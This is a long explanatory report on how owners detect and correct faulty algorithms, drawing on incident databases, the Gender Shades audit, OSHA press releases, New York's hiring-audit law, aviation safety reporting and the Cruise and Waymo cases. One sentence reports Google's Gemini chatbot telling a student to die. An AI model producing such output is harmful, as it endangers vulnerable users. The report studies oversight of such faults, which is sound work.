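Even when a campaign succeeded quickly, people already harmed often got no redress, because most owners didn't revisit the decisions they had made with the algorithm. One exception was in Britain, where a formula set A-level grades in 2020 because the pandemic prevented exams. After protests, exam boards withdrew the grades within about a week and replaced them with teachers' assessments.

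### What owners did after 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) counted responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public database of controversies involving AI and automation. They grouped the responses under four goals.

| Goal | Examples | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry, statements by the party responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations, lawsuits | 47% |
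| Remedy | Fines, prosecutions, compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Redesign, removal, discontinuation, new rules | 28% |

The most common response was a public statement by the party responsible, made in 51% of incidents. These statements included denials and excuses as well as apologies. Owners retired a product or feature in 47 incidents (4%), and 6% of incidents involved compensation.

"Reform" is broader than correction, since it includes new laws and the removal of single pieces of content. Responses included redesigning a system in 112 incidents, removing content or recalling a product in 121, and discontinuing something in 47. Some incidents had more than one of these responses, so between 11% and 26% of incidents had at least one. This share is an upper limit on reported corrections, because deleting a fake video doesn't change the software that made it.

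A language model did most of the sorting. When Xiao and colleagues checked a sample of its labels for types of response, 87% matched human judgements. Errors matter most for rare responses. If the model wrongly labelled 2% of the incidents without a discontinuation as having one, about 20 of the 47 recorded discontinuations would be false.

The incidents also differ from the cases in the first table. Many involve fake images, chatbots or copyright, and sometimes the party responsible is a criminal using someone else's software. The 4% is therefore weak evidence of how often a welfare agency stops using a faulty fraud model.

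### Denials and promises in 9,705 entries

Popchanovska and colleagues studied 9,705 entries from three incident databases. Their language model found no response in 2,803 of them, and they classified the responses in another 6,893. Investigation was the most common response. Owners restricted a system or its use in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the classified entries, depending on the database.

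Only 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries contained a denial or a similar defensive response. This doesn't show that owners usually accept blame, because the count misses those who stay silent. Journalists can quote an explicit denial, but they rarely write articles about months of silence. The label was also imprecise, since one entry counted as a denial was an executive telling a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

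The counts of reported responses include promises that may never have been kept, and some entries contain only general advice to users, such as checking a link before clicking on it. Real responses don't always last, either. The technology news site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors were found in many of them, but in February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Popchanovska and colleagues don't try to measure whether any response reduced harm.

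Their data also cannot show how long corrections took. They used one article for each entry, normally the first that the database linked to. An article from the week a fault became public can report an apology or a promised investigation, but not a repair made a year later. This timing may partly explain the low counts of lasting repairs.

The three studies also support each other less than their combined size suggests, because their sources overlap. Xiao and colleagues used AIAAIC, Popchanovska and colleagues used AIAAIC and two other databases, and Johnson and colleagues searched two of those three databases. All three studies depend heavily on what journalists chose to cover.

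### Corrections that never reach the news

Suppose 100 public bodies each find a fault in an algorithm. Forty fix it without any journalist hearing about it. Newspapers report on the other 60 bodies, of which 45 then fix the fault and 15 keep using the algorithm unchanged.

| Outcome | All 100 systems | Systems in a database built from news |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quietly | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed after a news story | 45 | 45 |
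| Still faulty after a news story | 15 | 15 |

The database includes only corrections that followed a news story, so it omits the 40 of 85 corrections (47%) that didn't need one. If those 40 took four months on average and the publicised ones took 30, the database would also overstate the average delay, showing 30 months instead of about 18.

If another 50 systems have faults that nobody has found, as OxRec did in 2019, owners have corrected 85 of the 150 faults, or 57%, while the database still shows 45 of 60, or 75%. The database leaves out quiet corrections, which makes owners look more dependent on publicity than they are. It also leaves out undiscovered faults, so oversight as a whole looks better than it is.

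Owners corrected the fault after publicity in three-quarters of the cases in the news database, but the data don't show whether they would have done so anyway. A news database can't be used to test whether publicity is necessary, because it leaves out faults that were corrected without it.

Real databases probably have the same bias. Popchanovska and colleagues note that companies usually record repairs, retraining and changes to monitoring in internal documents, while lawsuits and regulators' orders are more often public. Even the quiet corrections in the first table are known only because someone later published them. Without the inspectors' report, for example, OxRec's repair might have been recorded only in a software log.

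A fairer method starts with a list of systems in use rather than known scandals. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid asked the Dutch probation service to list all the algorithms it used, and the service listed seven. The inspectorate examined the four that estimate the risk of reoffending. It found coding errors in OxRec but none in the other three, which assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Four tools are too few to show how common such errors are. But inspectors who examined a random sample of several hundred public algorithms could estimate how many contain unnoticed faults. They could then track how long each fault took to be corrected, whether or not the press reported it.

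### Quiet checks that began with a scandal

Even a complete record of quiet corrections would not show whether the checks behind them exist because of an earlier tragedy. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid began supervising algorithms in 2025, and its first investigation of this kind was of the probation service. The foreword to its report justifies this supervision by citing the childcare benefits scandal and the case of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, whose checks on grants for students living away from home were indirectly discriminatory. The government apologised for those checks in March 2024.

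The scandal over families ruined by the tax authority may therefore have contributed to OxRec's correction. But the inspectors also had reasons unrelated to any scandal. Government bodies were using more algorithms, many people in the justice system are vulnerable, and OxRec had already attracted criticism. The scandals may have persuaded the inspectorate to act, or it may have used them as the best-known examples to justify work it would have done anyway. The foreword doesn't show which, since the inspectorate would have mentioned them in either case.

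Some corrections have links to much older disasters. The MHRA, the regulator that had QRISK2 switched off, descends partly from the drug safety system Britain built after thalidomide, a morning sickness drug, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. But Congress required yearly checks of PATTERN in the same law that called for the tool, before it could have harmed anyone. The researchers who found the faults in Epic's sepsis model were doing ordinary academic work. Earlier failures elsewhere may have influenced them too, but if any past disaster counts as the cause, no evidence could refute the claim that change requires tragedy.

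Asking how many tragedies it takes to change practice is more useful than asking whether one is needed. Suppose one scandal leads a government to create an inspectorate, which then quietly corrects 20 faults. All 20 corrections depend in a sense on that scandal, but 20 groups of people avoided a scandal of their own. Another country could copy the inspectorate without having a scandal first.

A tragedy doesn't reliably lead to better checks, even in the place where it happened. According to Dagblad010, the Dutch benefits agency has kept the criticised algorithm it uses to prevent debts and has not entered it in the public register, so citizens cannot check how it works.

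## Whether publicity changes practice without a tragedy

Oregon's child welfare department dropped its scoring tool two weeks after a critical article, but it may have been about to do so anyway. To test whether publicity causes such changes, some researchers have compared publicly named organisations with similar ones that were not named. Publicity probably wasn't the reason if both groups improve equally, but it probably was if only the named group improves, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with.

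### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of African and European parliaments, chosen to balance skin tone and sex. The programs rarely misjudged lighter-skinned men, but IBM's program misjudged about a third of darker-skinned women. Nobody had identified a person seriously hurt by these errors, so the audit tested what publicity could do without a tragedy.

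The researchers privately sent the companies the results and the planned publication date on 19 December 2017. The New York Times covered the audit on 9 February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

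| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst- and best-served groups, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
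| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed about as well as the named companies had before the audit. This is what we would expect if publicity caused the named companies' improvement. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate fell from 16% in 2017 to 8.7% in 2018, it improved about as much as the named companies, and general progress in face analysis could explain all of the improvement. The two groups of companies also weren't matched. The researchers picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the audit.

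The private notice also makes it hard to say what prompted the repairs. IBM released its new version 66 days after the notice and only two weeks after the newspaper story, so it had probably started work before the findings were public, though it knew they soon would be. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days. A cleaner test would also have warned some companies privately without any plan to publish.

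The repairs were narrow. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found that some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon made their largest concession only in June 2020, when they stopped or paused sales of face recognition to police. They did so during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, a tragedy that face recognition had not caused.

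### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

A much stronger comparison comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about employers whose fines for safety violations exceeded a fixed cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the cutoff.

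Suppose inspectors fine one factory $39,000 and another $41,000. The two are probably about equally dangerous, and neither manager knew that the extra $2,000 would matter. But the second factory is far more likely to be named in a press release and appear in the newspaper. If workplaces near it become safer than workplaces near the first, the press release is the most likely reason. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, comes close to assigning publicity at random.

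In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used the cutoff to study how other employers reacted. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and those workplaces had fewer injuries. The effect weakened with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away. For comparison, a single inspection reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. That number is less certain than the 73%, because his 2017 draft had the same 73% but estimated "at least 40" inspections.

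Being named publicly can hurt a company far more than the fine. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. OSHA's former head also recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. But according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), employers improved only in areas with strong unions. Employers elsewhere could ignore the publicity, presumably because their workers had little power to make demands.

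Publicity also prompted more tips from workers. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, applied the same cutoff to 554 press releases and more than a million tips. In the six months after a release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. Inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%, and OSHA found 21% more violations. The rise in violations need not contradict Johnson's finding of better compliance, since inspectors were making more visits and going where workers had reported problems. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the releases prevented 144 injuries over the longer term, or about one for every four releases.

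The rise in tips came mainly from releases that mentioned OSHA's programme for reporting hazards, and tips did not rise significantly when newspapers ignored the release. The rise disappeared after about six months. A regulator that relies on publicity therefore has to keep producing it and include where to report faults.

In the OSHA case, employers reacted to bad publicity about a neighbouring employer, but Amazon and Kairos did not visibly benefit from criticism of their competitors. One possible reason is that employers could expect an inspection and a press release about themselves, while no regulator was routinely testing face analysis software.

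### Mine safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety citations and injuries in their financial reports. This information was already on the US mine safety regulator's public website, so the new rule mainly brought it to investors.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not, before and after it took effect. In an invented example, injuries fall from 100 to 80 a year at the first group of mines and from 100 to 92 at the second. The second group shows what would probably have happened without the rule, so only the difference between 92 and 80, a drop of 13%, can be attributed to it. The Gender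 Shades comparison lacks a 2017 figure for Amazon, which would be the equivalent of the second group's initial 100.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the study also found about 13% fewer injuries, 11% fewer safety citations and a 0.9% loss of productivity. When a company reported a serious danger order to the SEC as well as on the regulator's website, its share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more than when the order appeared only on the website.

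These mines improved without each having its own disaster. But Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, so the disclosure itself may have depended on a tragedy. The mine belonged to a large listed company, and inspectors and investors may also have watched such companies more closely after the explosion, which would make the rule's effect look larger than it was.

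Disclosure to customers can also change practice. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) compared matched water systems between 1990 and 2001. It found that health violations fell after a 1996 law made suppliers report violations to their customers.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to choose applicants to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

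Nobody can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Some had stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Dropping a biased tool would be a kind of correction, but without an audit nobody knows whether these tools were biased.

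The audits that did appear were hard to use. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*, and these covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city kept no central register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers couldn't see whether the results had improved.

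The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But suppose another 20 women left the question about sex blank and none were selected. The true rate for women would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a result below 0.8 in this way. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

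In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

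The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full but refused to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. That is a serious gap, because an applicant who never receives a notice is unlikely to know that software rejected her. Enforcement may improve, since the department now has a more active commissioner, more money and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

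### AI risks in company filings

Investors, who seem to have made mines safer, also receive warnings about AI. Companies registered with the SEC must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked in *Whose Risks Count?* whether these warnings covered the harm that companies' AI systems later caused. They sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then examined 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports before and after the incident.

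In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next report. The companies themselves reported only 33 incidents, or 1.7%.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or after. Across all companies, filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of news. Unlike a customer hurt by a faulty product, the public usually can't sue when it loses some of its news sources.

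The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies could have achieved much of this drop by adding a few general sentences, because even a broad warning that AI may produce harmful output could count as covering an incident. When an incident's risk type was missing from earlier filings, companies added it to their next filing only 9% of the time. Mine owners, by contrast, had to report specific counts of citations and injuries, which investors could compare from quarter to quarter.

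The study also didn't measure whether disclosure reduced harm. Where companies did change their systems, Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the changes to regulators, courts or the press. Meta, for example, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Shareholder disclosures also don't cover organizations without shareholders, such as a government agency that wrongly accuses people of fraud. Of the 9,001 incidents in the study, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC.

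### When publicity works

Publicity seems to work best when it names who is responsible, concerns a fault that outsiders can measure, leads to a repeat test and reaches people who can penalize those responsible. The evidence is strongest for the last condition. The mines' records were already public, and safety improved when the records reached investors. OSHA's press releases all named employers and listed their violations, but employers responded only where workers had enough power to demand changes.

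This fits the calculation an owner makes when deciding whether to stop a faulty system. If exposure could have cost the invented city only €1 million instead of €10 million, the city would have kept its system running even if exposure had been certain.

Publicly naming organizations works badly when only those that cooperate are named. A New York employer that posted a poor audit result for its AI tool risked a lawsuit, while one that posted nothing attracted almost no attention. A public list of every employer using such tools, with a blank beside those that had posted no audit, would reverse the incentive to post nothing.

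The fault also has to be hard to dispute. People could agree that a program had mistaken a woman for a man, but they could not agree on whether COMPAS was fair.

None of these studies compared owners that expected a second test with owners that didn't, so the main argument for repeating tests is that they check owners' own figures. IBM reported that its new program misjudged about 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but the follow-up audit found 17%. IBM had counted only guesses made with at least 99% confidence.

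Welfare agencies and probation services don't have the customers or investors whose reactions mattered most in these studies. Claimants can't go elsewhere, defendants don't choose their risk score, and neither kind of agency has a share price. Publicity can change their practice only if it reaches a court, a regulator or the politicians who control the budget, and if those people are willing to use their power.

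## Reports from staff and operators: aviation, hospitals, medical devices and driverless cars

Publicity can only work after somebody has found a fault, and employees are often the first to notice one. Some industries therefore ask staff to report errors and near misses, and in some the law requires companies to report them. The best-known such system is in US aviation, and it began after an airliner crashed in a way that another airline's pilots had narrowly avoided.

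### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could go down to 1,800 feet straight away, an altitude that was safe only further along the route. The plane hit Mount Weather in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died (Werfelman, 2024).

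Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. Their airline learned of the error through its anonymous reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. The accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, adds that various organisations had seen a problem with the phrase "cleared for the approach" for several years.

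The near miss led the one airline that heard about it to change its practice before anyone had died, but a channel between airlines was created only after a tragedy.

### How a report travels

A pilot who mishears an instruction and descends to 4,000 feet instead of 5,000 can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the system since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but does not receive the reports, because the FAA can suspend pilots' licences. According to the pilots' association AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

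A NASA analyst with experience in the relevant branch of aviation reads the report and may call the pilot with questions. The analyst then removes anything that could identify the pilot. NASA stamps the date on the strip of the form that carries her name and sends it back to her as proof that she filed.

If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to fix it, but cannot make that organisation act. NASA also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, so a pilot at one airline can read about a mistake at another.

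The regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* bars the FAA from using the pilot's report against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of her mistake some other way, perhaps from the controller, it can still record a violation but will normally waive the penalty. To qualify, she must have filed the report within ten days, broken the rule unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years.

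NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, fewer than usual. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of these, flight attendants 1,302 and mechanics 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports, and 13 of them concerned airports.

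Reading so many reports takes experts, and there hasn't always been enough money to pay them. In an older InvestigateWest account, the system's director at the time said staff looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report, summarising it and adding it to the public database.

### Whether the reports prevent accidents

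Flying is far safer than it was in 1974, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the reporting system. NASA calls the number of accidents it prevented "unknowable". The system opened to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. AOPA notes that the TWA crash also led to better communication between pilots and controllers and to devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Either of these changes could have saved lives that might otherwise be credited to the reporting system.

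The best evidence comes from specific changes. For example, NASA says the reports had considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA is judging its own programme, but the claim is at least plausible, because accident records alone would contain little about the many times conversation distracted a crew without causing an accident.

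The reports can't show how often accidents or errors happen, because people choose whether to send them. Pilots might make 400 errors at one airport and report half of them, and make 500 at an equally busy airport and report a tenth. NASA would then receive 200 reports about the safer airport and 50 about the more dangerous one.

ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a separate reporting programme with 292 participating aviation organisations. Reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The fall is hard to interpret because the review lists better safety, better training and seasonal weather as possible reasons, but also the possibility that people were simply reporting less.

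Safety managers sometimes try to solve this problem with a fixed ratio. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurer, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. But a company can't use this ratio to work out how many disasters to expect from its count of harmless events, because the ratio depends on the hazard. A plane that descends too early over flat farmland will nearly always avoid a crash, whereas one of the two crews known to have made that error near Mount Weather that autumn died. An agency that adopted Heinrich's ratio might also mistake a drop in reporting for a drop in near misses.

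### The harm hospital staff leave out

Hospitals can measure how much harm their staff fail to report by searching patients' records for harm and comparing the results with the reports. Classen, Resar and colleagues did this in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (2011). Their reviewers searched 795 records from three US hospitals for clues, such as a drug that reverses an opioid overdose, then read further to check whether treatment had hurt the patient. Of the 393 harmful events that the study found by any method, the record review found 354 and voluntary reports covered four.

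A national study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), had less bleak but still poor results. In it, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems picked up 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. The inspector general's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, suggests some improvement, although the two studies' figures may not be strictly comparable.

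A reporting system that catches 14% of events can't be used to measure how often they happen, but it might still reveal most faults. If a badly designed pump harms 30 patients, and each case has an independent 14% chance of being reported, the chance that the hospital receives at least one report is 1 − 0.86³⁰, or about 99%.

However, missed reports are correlated. According to the 2012 study, staff did not think of 62% of the events as reportable, often because they took the harm for an ordinary complication. If everyone on a ward regards a certain kind of bleeding as normal, all 30 cases will go unreported. Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern among the shuttle engineers. Asking the same ward staff to file more reports would do little, but reviewing a random sample of records would help more. A welfare agency could sample its closed cases in the same way.

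### AI medical devices

US law requires manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctions in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors may choose whether to report.

Very few useful reports arrive about medical devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) looked at 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Most of the devices had none. It is hard to believe that hundreds of diagnostic programs went years without a serious mistake, though some may have worked perfectly.

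The forms are better suited to reporting a broken pump than a wrong prediction. A program that finds 90% of tumours misses one in ten even when it works as advertised, so a radiologist who notices a miss has no reason to call it a malfunction. If the program misses three in ten at a hospital with older scanners, each miss still looks like one of the expected ones. As with the reoffending scores, the fault is visible only when many cases are examined together. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system also fails to capture gradual changes, such as a shift in the patients a tool is used on.

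Even a sharp rise in reports can be hard to interpret. Reuters investigated a navigation system for sinus surgery in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026). The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the system's first three years or so on the market, before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports were unconfirmed, and surgeons may also have used the system much more after the change. The company that now owns it replied that a report shows only that the system was in use when something went wrong. To determine whether adding AI made the system less safe, investigators would need the number of operations before and after, and recordings of what the software displayed.

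Recalls are more encouraging, because each one identifies something to repair. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA authorising the device. Few people outside medicine have heard of any of them, so they add to the evidence that companies repair faults without a scandal. They also suggest that companies could have found many of these faults before launch. But FDA recalls don't cover products the agency doesn't regulate, such as Epic's first sepsis model.

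### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars offer a comparison between a public tragedy and a run of near misses under the same regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

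The next day Cruise briefed officials from several agencies. Cruise later disclosed that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, including some of those who gave the briefings. They planned to play a video rather than describe the dragging themselves. In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, and nobody described it, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The DMV said it learned of the dragging only from another agency, according to Luu's notes on a law firm's review commissioned by Cruise. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled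 all 950 of its cars, according to Newsday.

The law firm's review is the main source for what happened inside Cruise, but the legal scholar Smith (2024) urges some caution about it. The firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and its report does not mention General Motors' internal discussions.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had more warning. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the repair, a software update that Waymo began installing on 16 June and had installed on all its driverless cars by 29 June. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

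The problem came back, and Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere.

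| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One car ran over and dragged a pedestrian | Three cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to pass a police traffic break |
| Injuries | One person, seriously hurt | None, according to Waymo |
| State's response | Suspended all driverless permits | Barred the cars from freeways |
| Time from event to response | 22 days | 6 days |

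The DMV therefore acted against Waymo faster than it had against Cruise, and without a victim. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's reason, "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. But the six days understate how long the process took. Seven months had passed since the first incident in Phoenix, and Waymo's quick repair in June had not ended the fault. The DMV may also have acted faster because of the viral video, the memory of Cruise, and an accident in January, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

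Another of Waymo's repairs is in doubt, and a quick repair is of little use unless someone checks that it worked. In September 2025 Waymo found, through its own monitoring, that one of its cars had slowed for a school bus and then driven on before the bus retracted its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software within about six weeks. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the known violations came after it, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports.

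Waymo can change its whole fleet in two weeks because it owns every car, whereas Epic had to wait for each hospital to install its new sepsis model.

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If that holds on freeways, the ban will put passengers who switch to ordinary taxis in more danger. But the figure is an average over mostly uneventful driving, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a road worker standing behind a row of cones.

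#### What mandatory crash reporting added

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Under the rules in force in 2023, Cruise had to file a report within one day, including a written account of events before, during and after the crash, and update it on the tenth day. Both reports left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, ten days after losing its permits, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

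Mandatory reporting made the omission in this case punishable, but it did not uncover the missing fact. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October, which proved more useful than the form. Cruise admitted filing a false report and paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. These are small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits surely hurt more. Still, without a duty to describe the crash in writing, prosecutors would have had only a failed video call on which to base a case.

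In its settlement with Cruise, NHTSA also required information that it thought ordinary crash reports lacked. For two years Cruise had to report how many miles its cars drove in each postcode area, which software it had changed, and which traffic violations it knew of, even if police had issued no ticket. Regulators can use mileage to calculate a crash rate, and violations can reveal a fault before it causes a crash.

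Crash reports could reveal little about the problems Waymo's cars had in construction zones, because the cars hadn't crashed. Those incidents entered the federal record through Waymo's recall reports. Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had also voluntarily told state and federal regulators about the problem in the spring. A regulator that receives only crash reports has to wait for a crash or rely on companies to disclose other problems voluntarily.

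### From the cockpit to the benefits office

A pilot who reports a near miss could have died in it, whereas a benefits officer loses nothing when a system wrongly flags someone and stops their rent money, and often never hears what happened next. Pilots also tend to notice when they have nearly hit something, but Dutch probation officers could not see that someone had swapped OxRec's formulas. Voluntary reports from agency staff will probably catch faults that conflict with what staff see in the files, such as the excess of fraud findings noticed in Michigan, but miss faults that produce normal-looking results.

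Immunity is worth less to agency staff too. Pilots value a promise of immunity from the FAA because the FAA can take away their living. A caseworker has more to fear from her manager, and an outside body can't protect her from a dull posting or a bad reference. Removing her name from a report may not help if only two people worked on the case. She would need legal protection against retaliation. That protection should not extend to the agency, which would still owe money to the people it had wrongly accused.

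An independent recipient of reports is easier to copy. A body outside the Dutch tax authority could have received Sandra Palmen's memo in 2017 and compared it with the ombudsman's findings. Alerts between organisations would also help, because agencies repeat each other's mistakes. Australia began its Robodebt pilot in the same month that claimants sued Michigan officials over MiDAS, which also averaged earnings. Australian officials already had legal advice against averaging, so an alert might have changed nothing, but it would have made it harder for them to treat that advice as a technicality.

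Driverless cars are in some ways a better model than aviation for AI in agencies and firms, because Waymo's office staff, like the staff of those organizations, don't share the danger with the people their system could harm, such as road workers. Regulators make up for this with recordings, compulsory reports and the power to take cars off the road. A welfare agency could keep a log of every case its AI tool flags and the outcome, and let inspectors read the log and suspend the tool. The log would have to include stopped payments and reversed decisions as well as proven injuries to avoid repeating the gap in crash reporting.

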